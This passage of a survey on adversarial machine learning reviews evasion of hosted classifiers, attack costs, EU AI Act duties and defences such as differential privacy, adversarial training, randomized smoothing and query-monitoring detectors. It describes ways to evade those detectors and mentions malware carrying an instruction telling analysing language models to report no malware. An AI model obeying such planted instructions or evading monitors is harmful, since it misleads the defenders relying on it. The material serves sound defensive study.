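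A phishing website, which imitates a bank or shop to collect passwords, must fool a person as well as the classifier. Apruzzese (2022) points out that hosts take these sites down quickly, that a site becomes useless once it appears on a blocklist, and that visitors give nothing away just by landing on one. Most phishing attempts fail. Fooling the classifier gives the site more time to collect passwords and leaves the end user as the last check.

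That check is not very reliable. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed people phishing pages altered to evade detection. Most of the altered pages deceived them about as well as ordinary phishing pages did.

### Fraud scoring and identity checks

A fraud classifier rarely makes the final decision alone. A bank may hold a suspicious payment, ask the cardholder to confirm it, or send it to an analyst. When a fraudulent payment gets through, the shop or the bank usually bears the loss, and the cardholder has to dispute the charge.

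Fraudsters also get few attempts, because the bank may block the stolen card after any declined payment. Banks tend to train fraud classifiers on their own records, so fraudsters cannot easily practise on the same model through an account of their own, as they could with a ready-made classifier.

The clearest criminal case in this field involved an identity check. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue in which two fraudsters defeated a Chinese face-recognition system in 2018. They used photographs of other people to create lifelike images and fed these to the system in place of a live camera picture. Their shell company then issued fake tax invoices. The tax authority, which relied on the system, lost money, and the people in the photographs had their faces linked to a fraud.

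Eykholt and colleagues call this a real case of adversarial evasion, though closer to brute force than to the attacks in research papers. These images might well have fooled a person too, so they were not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

Two of the best-known entries in ATLAS concern security products. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* and *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which reproduce the records, classify both as exercises by researchers, although they are sometimes cited as attacks in the wild.

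In the first case, the email-security company Proofpoint included its classifier's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores, trained a substitute model on them and used it to design emails that the real system rated too favourably. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the public register of security vulnerabilities. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) objected that customers commonly use the affected spam engine together with a second scoring service. That service could have caught some of the emails, but the objection does not show how many.

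In the second case, researchers at Skylight Cyber found one alteration that got almost any malicious file they tried past Cylance's malware detector. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, it succeeded with all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. This is more worrying than an attack that must be worked out again for each file. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned that even unsophisticated attackers could use it.

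Staff at the antivirus company Kaspersky used a substitute model to attack their own malware detector, much as Papernot and colleagues did with a digit classifier. According to Eykholt and colleagues, they assumed a cloud service that returned only "malicious" or "harmless", and their altered files evaded the detector. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* reports that a red team, which attacks systems to test them, also fooled a live Azure service. But this team had the target model and its data, which an outsider would first have to steal.

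Criminals have also started to write malware meant to deceive language models. In June 2025, Check Point Research described a malware sample in circulation that contained an instruction for any language model analysing it to report no malware. The attempt failed on the models that Check Point tested, but it required no knowledge of gradients or decision boundaries.

### Using an image filter for another task

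Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, present an attack they call Backdoor-as-a-Service, which is meant to make a hosted classifier perform a task its owner never intended. Their main target was a filter from the company FalconsAI that sorts pictures into "normal" and "not safe for work". They laid a fixed pattern over photographs of faces and used the filter's two labels to sort the people into two groups.

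A genetic algorithm searched for the pattern. It tried 32 patterns on 800 faces in each round and ran for up to 1,000 rounds, for a total of up to 25.6 million queries. Over three runs, the filter was 73% to 86% accurate at separating faces that the data set labels black from those it labels white. For age and gender, its accuracy was only 64% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The patterns consist of large patches, so compressing, blurring or slightly shifting the images lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points.

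Cerreta and Costa say that the attacker needs only the prediction interface, but their search uses confidence scores, so label-only access would not be enough for the attack as they tested it. Their tool also uses saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to the classifier, to decide where to alter the picture. The method they cite for these maps computes gradients from the model's parameters, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of black-box access. They ran the filter on their own computer, where no provider could notice millions of similar queries.

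"Backdoor" is also the wrong word, because this attacker plants nothing in the model, unlike the dishonest company in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example. The filter still gives other users the same answers. The older term "adversarial reprogramming" fits better, although Cerreta and Costa distinguish their method from it because reprogramming usually requires more access to the model.

It is hard to see what harm the attack does. The attacker started the search with 7,000 labelled faces, which would be enough to train an ordinary classifier at home, and a provider that charges per query would earn money from the attack.

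Cerreta and Costa suggest that the method could help find bias, because in all 12 runs on ethnicity the patterns assigned white faces to "not safe for work". But the formula that guides their search fixes in advance which group should receive which label. If they kept the groups in the order they list them, white faces would get that label by design. Repeating the search with the groups swapped would show whether the order explains the result.

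### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At a research seminar in 2022, several participants from industry dismissed much of this work, saying that "real attackers guess". To test that view, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that had resulted from adversarial examples.

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 evasive pages and found text and image tricks that criminals have known for decades.

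Similar doubts persist in network intrusion detection, the subject of *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). Outsiders cannot normally query intrusion detection systems, and attackers cannot freely change the features of network traffic because those features depend on each other. The paper describes blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as a more practical threat.

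Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers scrutinise defences far more strictly than attacks. Their example is a 2023 paper in which a hospital employee looks at a patient's file without permission, then opens other files to hide this from a classifier that monitors access. The attack assumes that the employee knows the classifier's parameters. When the employee had only part of the access log, the success rate for the extra file openings fell from 100% to 25%. Even that part contained almost 25,000 entries a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Someone with enough access to carry out the attack could probably switch off the monitoring.

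Practitioners report few attacks too. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 respondents said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five described an attack on the machine learning itself, and three of those involved evasion. Two of these concerned autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third described job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked.

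These findings are good evidence that simple methods are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would not include attacks that made the detector confidently wrong. It might include attacks that used a label-only search and stopped just past the decision boundary, so it is more informative about those.

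Incident databases have a similar weakness, since they depend on victims noticing attacks and being willing to report them. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the 28 organisations interviewed lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. In another study, cited in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), 24% of the practitioners interviewed had not heard of any of the common types of attack. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by returning to their claim about whether real attackers compute gradients, and write, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

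The slogan also misses part of the threat, because a boundary search is a form of organised guessing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes that attackers could try random changes and keep the best one, and that a gradient mainly helps them decide where to look first. The job applicants and the users who probed comment filters were already doing a crude version of this by hand. The same kind of attacker could use software that does it in 20 queries.

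### What an attack costs

Google has for years charged $1.50 per 1,000 images for labels from Cloud Vision, with the first 1,000 images each month free and a lower price of $1 per 1,000 above five million. At these rates, the query fees for three attacks would be as follows, ignoring the free images:

| Aim of the attack | Queries | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label for one image (Liu and colleagues) | 19 | $0.03 |
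| A chosen wrong label for one image, from labels alone (Ilyas and colleagues) | 2.7 million | $4,050 |
| A pattern that gives the filter a new task (Cerreta and Costa) | 25.6 million | $28,100 |

Only Liu and colleagues ran their attack on Google's service, so the last two rows show what the same number of queries would cost there. The first query count is an average and the second a median.

The three cents doesn't include the attacker's time. At $50 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $400, as much as 267,000 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three gave any cost in money and none counted human labour.

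A 2021 contest shows why the number of queries is an incomplete measure of an attacker's effort. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry would probably have preferred the third-placed team's approach, despite the extra queries.

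The sum also omits the accounts the attacker loses and the altered inputs that fail later in the chain. At the invented success rate of 18%, an attacker needs 5.6 altered images on average for one success, which raises the fee from three cents to 16 cents. Labour remains the larger expense unless the attacker can reuse the result. If $400 of work produces an alteration that works in 10,000 emails, the labour costs four cents per email. A universal alteration like the one for Cylance is therefore much more attractive to criminals than a search they must repeat for every file.

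### Who has to act

Providers can fix a classifier's errors, and customers can limit the harm from those that remain. Cylance corrected its detector centrally, and products that had connected to its servers since July 21, 2019 should have received the patch automatically. A provider of a hosted classifier can likewise correct it for all its customers at once. But CERT/CC could not tell whether Cylance's patch covered similar tricks, and it advised companies to add other layers of defense, such as a scan by the mail server. Only the customer can add those layers or decide that a label alone should not release a payment.

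Cloud contracts divide responsibility less clearly. Under what Amazon calls its shared responsibility model, the provider protects the infrastructure and the customer protects what it builds there, including its data and access rights. An adversarial example exploits the classifier rather than the servers or passwords. If the customer trained the classifier with its own code, the weakness is plainly the customer's responsibility. Responsibility is less clear with a ready-made classifier, because the customer cannot retrain the model but still decides what happens after each label. Cloud providers' service-level agreements typically promise availability, which a service can provide even when its labels are wrong.

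Amazon's and Google's terms have also long forbidden customers to reverse engineer their services. These clauses are mainly about source code, so it is uncertain how far they apply to someone who only sends images and reads the labels. Because they bind the customer who signed the contract, they deter honest testers but not criminals with false accounts. Amazon and Microsoft do let customers run many security tests on their own cloud resources without asking first, but those rules grew out of network security. A customer who wants to send thousands of altered images to a shared classifier would be wise to get written permission. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which give outsiders permission to test and a reward for reporting flaws.

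In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to a level that suits their purpose. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. After this year's postponement, these duties start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

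The Act uses "provider" differently from the cloud industry, to mean whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that trains a credit classifier on a cloud platform for its own use would normally be the provider, and the duty to withstand adversarial examples would fall on the bank. But the Act also requires a written agreement under which suppliers of components give the provider the information and technical access it needs. This requirement may be the best legal argument a bank with an automatically trained classifier has for learning more about the model than the platform normally shows.

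Most of the applications discussed above fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation or ordinary malware filters, and it explicitly excludes financial fraud detection and biometric checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The recruitment system that job applicants spammed would be covered, but the face check that the tax fraudsters defeated probably would not.

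## Defences that change the model or its answers

The simplest defence for a prediction API is to stop returning confidence scores. In the tests described earlier, attackers without scores needed 20 to 100 times as many queries to copy a small model, and more than 200 times as many to force a chosen wrong label on a photograph. Membership inference also needed far more queries but was almost as accurate. The substitute attack by Papernot and colleagues never used scores, so hiding them would not slow it.

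Hiding scores may protect individuals better than the average accuracy of attacks suggests. According to *OSLO*, earlier label-only attacks identified few members of the training data when false positives were kept rare. But this is a weakness of those attacks, and later ones were designed to overcome it.

When an API returns only labels, honest customers cannot treat doubtful cases differently. A bank, for example, cannot pick out the payments with the least certain predictions and send them to an analyst. The provider could apply the bank's threshold itself and return "unsure" as an extra label, but this would give an attacker a second boundary to search for. In a two-class logistic regression with a threshold of 0.9, the distance from the decision boundary to the edge of the "unsure" region is 2.2/‖w‖. An attacker who knows the threshold could use this distance to work out ‖w‖, the scale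 of the weights, which cannot be determined from ordinary labels.

### Rounded, noisy and misleading scores

Rounding scores inconveniences customers less than hiding them, since a threshold of 0.90 works almost as well with two decimal places as with ten. Rounding mainly slows attacks that depend on tiny changes in a score. Tramèr and colleagues found that it hinders copying a logistic regression much less than hiding the scores does. Choquette-Choo and colleagues think returning fewer digits or fewer classes is unlikely to stop label-only membership inference.

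Random noise gives limited protection because an attacker can average it out. If a service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to a score, the average of n answers to the same query has an error of about 0.05/√n, or 0.005 after 100 queries. The service could always give the same answer to the same input, but the attacker could then average over imperceptibly different inputs. Noise affects a label-only attack only if it is large enough to change the top label, in which case honest customers get wrong answers too.

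In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two noise defences against the label-only search that needed about 20 queries on commercial services. One defence adds noise before the classifier and the other adds it after. The attack succeeded every time, averaging 29 queries against the first defence and 20 against the second. However, the altered photographs were at ℓ2 distances of 28.2 and 29.2 from the originals, more than the paper's main tests allowed.

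A service can also choose the errors it adds to its scores to disrupt attackers who train a copy of the model on those scores. In 2020, Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues proposed such a defence, called prediction poisoning. Each answer gives the copy a gradient to follow during training. The defence changes the scores, within a fixed limit, to turn this gradient as far as possible from its original direction. The researchers reported that it raised the attacker's error rate by a factor of up to 85.

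One version of their defence changes the scores but never the top label. It might turn scores of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 into 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44. This doesn't affect a customer who needs only the label, but one who acts only on scores above 0.6 would now ignore the answer. An attacker can discard the scores and train on the unchanged labels, in which case the defence protects the model no better than returning only labels would.

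*MemGuard* (2019) defends against membership inference by altering the model's scores. The attacker uses a classifier to recognise members' scores, so MemGuard computes a small change that would turn the scores into an adversarial example and mislead such a classifier. It applies this change with a calculated probability. The top label stays the same, and the average distortion is guaranteed to stay within a limit.

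Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this approach confidence masking. They found that it protected against attacks that use scores, but their label-only attacks worked almost as well against MemGuard as against an undefended model. *LDL* (2022) therefore tries to hide the distance to the decision boundary instead, by keeping the label constant within a sphere around each queried record.

### Differential privacy

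Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record, whether the service returns labels, scores or explanations. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^η × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number η limits how much one record can affect the result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, such as 1 in 100,000. (Most papers write ε instead of η, the same letter as for a perturbation bound.)

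The definition limits the success of membership inference. An attack with a false-positive rate of FPR can correctly identify at most e^η × FPR + δ of the members. With η = 1 and one false positive per 1,000 non-members, that is about 0.27% of members. With η = 8, e^η is 2,981 and the limit exceeds 100%, so the definition guarantees no protection at that false-positive rate. Real attacks may still identify far fewer members than the limit allows.

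The usual method changes gradient descent. The training program computes a separate gradient for each record, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, adds random noise to their sum and then updates the parameters. The length limit restricts each record's influence, and the noise hides what remains of it.

The noise also makes the classifier less accurate. When Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced this version of the method in 2016, their MNIST classifier was 97% accurate at η = 8, 95% at η = 2 and 90% at η = 0.5, compared with 98.3% without privacy. The loss is larger on photographs. In 2022, Soham De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at η = 8 without extra training data, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare cases, because noise that hides one patient's record can also hide a pattern that only a few patients share.

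In PATE, an alternative that *LDL* mentions, the provider trains many classifiers on separate parts of the private data and lets them vote on the labels of public examples, with noise added to the vote count. Because the parts are separate, one private record can change only one vote. Only a final model trained on those labels answers queries. Less drastic measures, such as penalising large parameters or randomly switching off neurons during training, reduce overfitting and often leakage, but *LDL* points out that they give no formal guarantee.

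*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists differential privacy among the defences against copying. Training with differential privacy protects the training records, but it does not stop an attacker from copying the classifier. Even a perfect copy would not break the privacy guarantee, because it would reveal no more about the records than the original did. To hinder copying, the provider would have to randomise the answers, which has the drawbacks already described. The survey also lists watermarks, such as secret inputs with unusual labels, which do not prevent copying but may help an owner recognise a copy.

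### Gradient masking

None of these measures is designed to stop adversarial examples. Many defences built to stop them only hide the gradient, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, has no useful gradient because a tiny change to an image almost never changes which training example is closest. An attacker can still craft adversarial examples on a smooth approximation of the classifier and transfer them to the original.

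Defensive distillation shows how a gradient can disappear while the boundary stays where it was. The method trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities. During training, the networks divide each sum zⱼ by a temperature T before turning it into a probability:

Fⱼ(x) = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

After training, T returns to 1, so the network uses much larger sums and its probabilities become extreme. In the earlier invented two-class example, z was 2.2 and the correct class had a probability of 0.9, so the loss changes with z at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If every parameter becomes 20 times larger, z rises to 44 and the rate falls to about 8 × 10⁻²⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. The fast gradient sign method then has no gradient sign to use. Every image still keeps its label, because multiplying z by 20 does not change whether it is positive.

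Papernot and colleagues locally trained distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Distillation protected the classifiers against the fast gradient sign method when the researchers computed the attack directly on them, but adversarial examples crafted on a substitute model succeeded at all three temperatures. The substitute had learned the approximate decision boundary from the classifier's labels but had not been distilled, so its gradients were intact. A boundary search would also get around the defence, since it uses no gradients.

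In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to move the boundary instead. At each step, the training program looks for the most damaging change δ within the perturbation bound and adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting cost:

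minimise the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of c(F, x + δ, y) ]

Programs can only approximate this maximum for a deep network. Papernot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to make new adversarial examples after every batch of ordinary digits. They then attacked the trained network both directly and through a substitute:

| ε in training | ε in attack | Direct attack succeeds | Transferred attack succeeds |
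|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training at 0.15 made the network look safer than it was. The direct attack had full access to the parameters, so it should have done at least as well as the transferred one, but it did much worse, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Training at 0.3 nearly eliminated both attacks at that bound, though both worked somewhat better at 0.4.

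The 1.31% figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers trained and tested the network with the same one-step method. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a classifier can overfit to the type of attack used in training. An attack that takes many small steps might have succeeded far more often.

Papernot and colleagues also tried to defend a classifier on Google's Prediction API. The service could not generate adversarial examples at each step of training, so they added large numbers of them at infrequent intervals. The classifier mislabelled 8.75% of ordinary digits and, after six rounds of substitute training, 100% of the adversarial ones. The defence probably failed because examples made in advance exploit the weaknesses the model has at that point, and further training changes the parameters and creates new weaknesses that those examples do not cover.

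Google's current automated training still seems to have this limitation, since a customer can upload altered pictures but cannot have the program make new ones as the model changes. Customers who write their own training code or import a finished model can use adversarial training and still rent an endpoint. Only the provider can use adversarial training on a ready-made classifier.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Using ten gradient steps to alter each batch takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. One-step methods need less but still have poor results on harder images. For example, *SORA* (2026) trained a small network on 100 ImageNet classes. The network labelled 57.26% of ordinary images correctly, but only 18.56% under attack at a bound of 8/255.

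### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Researchers compare defended models on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. One attack is not enough for a reliable test. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 11 RobustBench models were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under a single 100-step gradient attack.

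Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from the ranking with ordinary classifiers. These are the results for the most robust model on each set of images, with ℓ∞ bounds:

| Images | Bound | Best ordinary model | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
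| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Part of the loss comes from comparing different network designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same design, the 30 defended ImageNet models were 8.52 points less accurate on average. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published sources and sometimes used figures from an older training recipe when a better one existed, so the true loss may be larger. However, the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, and more recent methods may do better.

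A customer pays this cost on every ordinary image, whether or not anyone attacks. The average defended ImageNet model had an accuracy of 46.69% under attack. If we assume that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the defended model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers send more than about 15% of the images:

8.52 / (8.52 + 46.69) ≈ 0.15

Few applications face so many attacks. But if an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, adversarial training breaks even when only about 0.2% of inputs are attacks. It therefore makes more sense for a malware detector than for an app that sorts holiday photos.

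Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal reported in 2019 that several defences against adversarial examples increased leakage about the training data. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples in particular, and label-only membership attacks measure an example's distance from that boundary.

### Label-only attacks on defended models

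Liu and colleagues tested their search on an ImageNet network that had undergone adversarial training with a bound of 8/255, or about 0.031. They used 200 photographs and allowed up to 1,000 queries for each. The most successful version of the attack had these results:

| ℓ∞ bound in attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 28.0% |
| 0.05 | 50.5% |
| 0.08 | 73.5% |
| 0.10 | 87.0% |

The paper's main comparison uses the 50.5% success rate, but that attack could make changes about 60% larger than those the network was trained to resist. When changes were kept roughly within the training bound, the attack succeeded on 28% of the photographs. The defence still helped considerably at the larger limit of 0.05, where the same version of the attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 95.5% of the time. The best success rate against a defended CIFAR-10 classifier was 22.5%.

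Hiding scores mostly slows an attack, whereas adversarial training leaves fewer errors within the bound for the attacker to find. However, when the attack succeeded on the ImageNet network at a bound of 0.05, it needed only 143 queries on average.

### Randomized smoothing

A better attack could still lower the accuracy of an adversarially trained model. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance of the input. The service makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every component of each copy, and returns the label that the classifier F chooses most often.

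Let p_A be the probability that F gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the second most common. The smoothed label cannot change as long as the ℓ2 length of the alteration is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

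When the boundary between two classes is flat, this number is the input's distance from it. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the input is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Moving the input to the boundary leaves only half of its noisy copies with the original label. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary allows a smaller alteration to change the result.

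The guarantee applies even if the attacker knows all the parameters, but it covers only very small changes. A change with an ℓ2 length of 0.64, spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 components, alters each component by less than half a brightness level. The RobustBench bound of 4/255 permits lengths of up to 6.1. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object would usually exceed the certified distance. The guarantee means that a small change cannot alter the label, but the label may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was both correct and certifiably stable up to a length of 0.5 on 49% of images.

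Certification also takes many runs of the model, because the service has to estimate p_A by sampling. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the service can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). Taking p_B as 1 − p_A and keeping σ at 0.5, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for p_A | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
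| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.90 |

Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs to choose the label for one image and another 100,000 to certify it. A service that returns the smoothed label without a certificate can use far fewer runs. More noise can increase the certified distance, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

Because smoothing needs only labels, a customer can apply it to a hosted classifier without the provider's help. At Cloud Vision's price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, one certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies of an image would cost $150. The classifier must also label noisy images accurately, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Customers who use automated training can upload noisy copies of their training images, which, unlike adversarial examples, remain useful as the model changes. For ready-made classifiers, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed in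 2020 that a second network remove most of the noise before each query, and they tested this on image services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai.

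## Defences that watch the queries

Attacks on a hosted classifier can show up in its query log even when no single query looks suspicious. A boundary search sends many versions of one picture. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that the ℓ2 distance between consecutive attack queries on ImageNet photographs was on average 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two ordinary photographs picked at random. An attacker copying a model needs more varied queries, but often generates them by formula. The attack by Papernot and colleagues creates each new image by changing an earlier one by a step of fixed size, so the same few distances recur.

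Stateful detection looks for queries that closely resemble earlier ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design. The service summarises each query, compares the summary with those it has stored, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close.

### Measuring what a user has learned

An early monitor for hosted models ignored the shape of the traffic and estimated how good a copy each user could already build. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed it for decision trees and tested it on BigML. The monitor stores a user's queries and answers and trains its own tree on them, as an attacker would. It then tests this tree on a set S of labelled records from the model's owner. If pᵢ is the share of records in class i, the uncertainty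 about a record's class is

Entropy(S) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A tree T sorts the records into leaves, Sₗ, and its information gain is the amount by which this reduces the uncertainty:

IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σₗ (|Sₗ| / |S|) × Entropy(Sₗ)

The user's "extraction status" is the gain of the monitor's tree as a percentage of the gain of the original. Suppose S holds 200 loans, half of them good, so the entropy is 1 bit. The original tree sorts them into two leaves of 100 that are each 95% pure, for a gain of 0.71. The leaves of the monitor's tree are only 80% pure, for a gain of 0.28, so the status is 39%. A copy that is right 80% of the time may already be useful, so an owner should not wait for a status near 100% before acting.

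A second version stores much less. For each leaf of the original tree, it keeps only the smallest and largest value the user has tried in each field. These ranges form a box, and the monitor compares the volume of a user's boxes with the volume of each class. This works only for numerical fields, and it can understate what the user knows. Someone who has explored 90% of the range of each of ten fields has covered 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the volume.

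Both versions can also look for users who pool their answers. Among 1,000 users there are about 8 trillion possible groups of five, so the first version starts with the best-informed user and keeps adding whoever contributes most, which means building about 5,000 trees.

Kesarwani and colleagues report that information gain closely tracked the accuracy of a user's tree as its training data grew. But the monitor cannot distinguish a thief from a good customer, because a bank that checks 10,000 honest loan applications also learns a lot about the model. Kesarwani and colleagues also suggest using the status to set prices, which seems better than using it to close accounts.

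### Testing whether distances look natural

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, used the spacing of the queries instead. For each new query, their detector finds the distance to the nearest stored query from the same client that got the same label. Honest queries produce distances that roughly follow a bell curve, while formula-made queries produce spikes. Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector removes extreme values and computes a standard measure of fit, the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

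W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values a bell curve would lead us to expect. W is close to 1 for a good fit, and the detector raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. The researchers ran two published attacks and two of their own against classifiers of digits and traffic signs. The table shows how many queries each attack made before the alarm:

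| Attack | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Signs, threshold 0.87 | Signs, threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Juuti and colleagues, random directions | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Juuti and colleagues, colour changes | Not tested | 550 | 440 |

Every attack except the Tramèr attack began with 100 real images of digits or 430 of signs, and triggered the alarm almost as soon as it switched to artificial images. The Tramèr attack began with 5,000 random inputs, which passed this test as natural.

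The strictest threshold for signs caught every attack and raised false alarms in only 0.1% of blocks of 50 honest queries. That figure excludes a separate simulation of an honest user, a car that photographs each sign 30 times as it approaches. In that simulation, the same threshold raised many false alarms.

Juuti and colleagues also calculated that hiding an attack among decoys would take three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself. The number is probably higher in practice, because suitable decoys are hard to make. For one attack on a digit-recognition model, the total rises from 1,600 queries to 15,874. At Cloud Vision's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the bill rises from $2.40 to $24, which would deter few attackers.

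Some attacks can evade PRADA without decoys. Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class logistic regressions with an average of 41 queries, too few for PRADA to have run its first test. *ES Attack* (2020), which copies models using synthetic images, reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 queries and responded too slowly for a commercial provider. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA is suited to detecting attacks that mix real and altered images, but not several later copying methods.

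### Remembering earlier pictures

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a detector for boundary searches and similar attacks. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to a picture and to slightly shifted, rotated or brightened versions of it. The service stores these lists separately for each account and flags a new query if the average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in the store is too small. After flagging a query, the service empties the store and may close the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

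The defence's success was measured by the number of detections per adversarial example, since the attacker could lose an account with each detection. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues made 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack made 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 stored neighbours.

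Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector with disguised queries. The best attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average. An attacker with a single account could avoid every alarm by waiting for old queries to expire. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, attacking one picture this way would take more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the old ones by sending random pictures, which would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without the defence.

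These estimates assume attacks that need thousands of queries. The search by Liu and colleagues needed about 20 queries per image on commercial services, so on a new account it would usually finish before this detector could raise an alarm.

No detector of this kind can catch an attacker who crafts adversarial examples on a substitute model without querying the service. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with adversarial training on examples from other models. The success rate of transferred one-step examples fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

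### Fingerprints of every query

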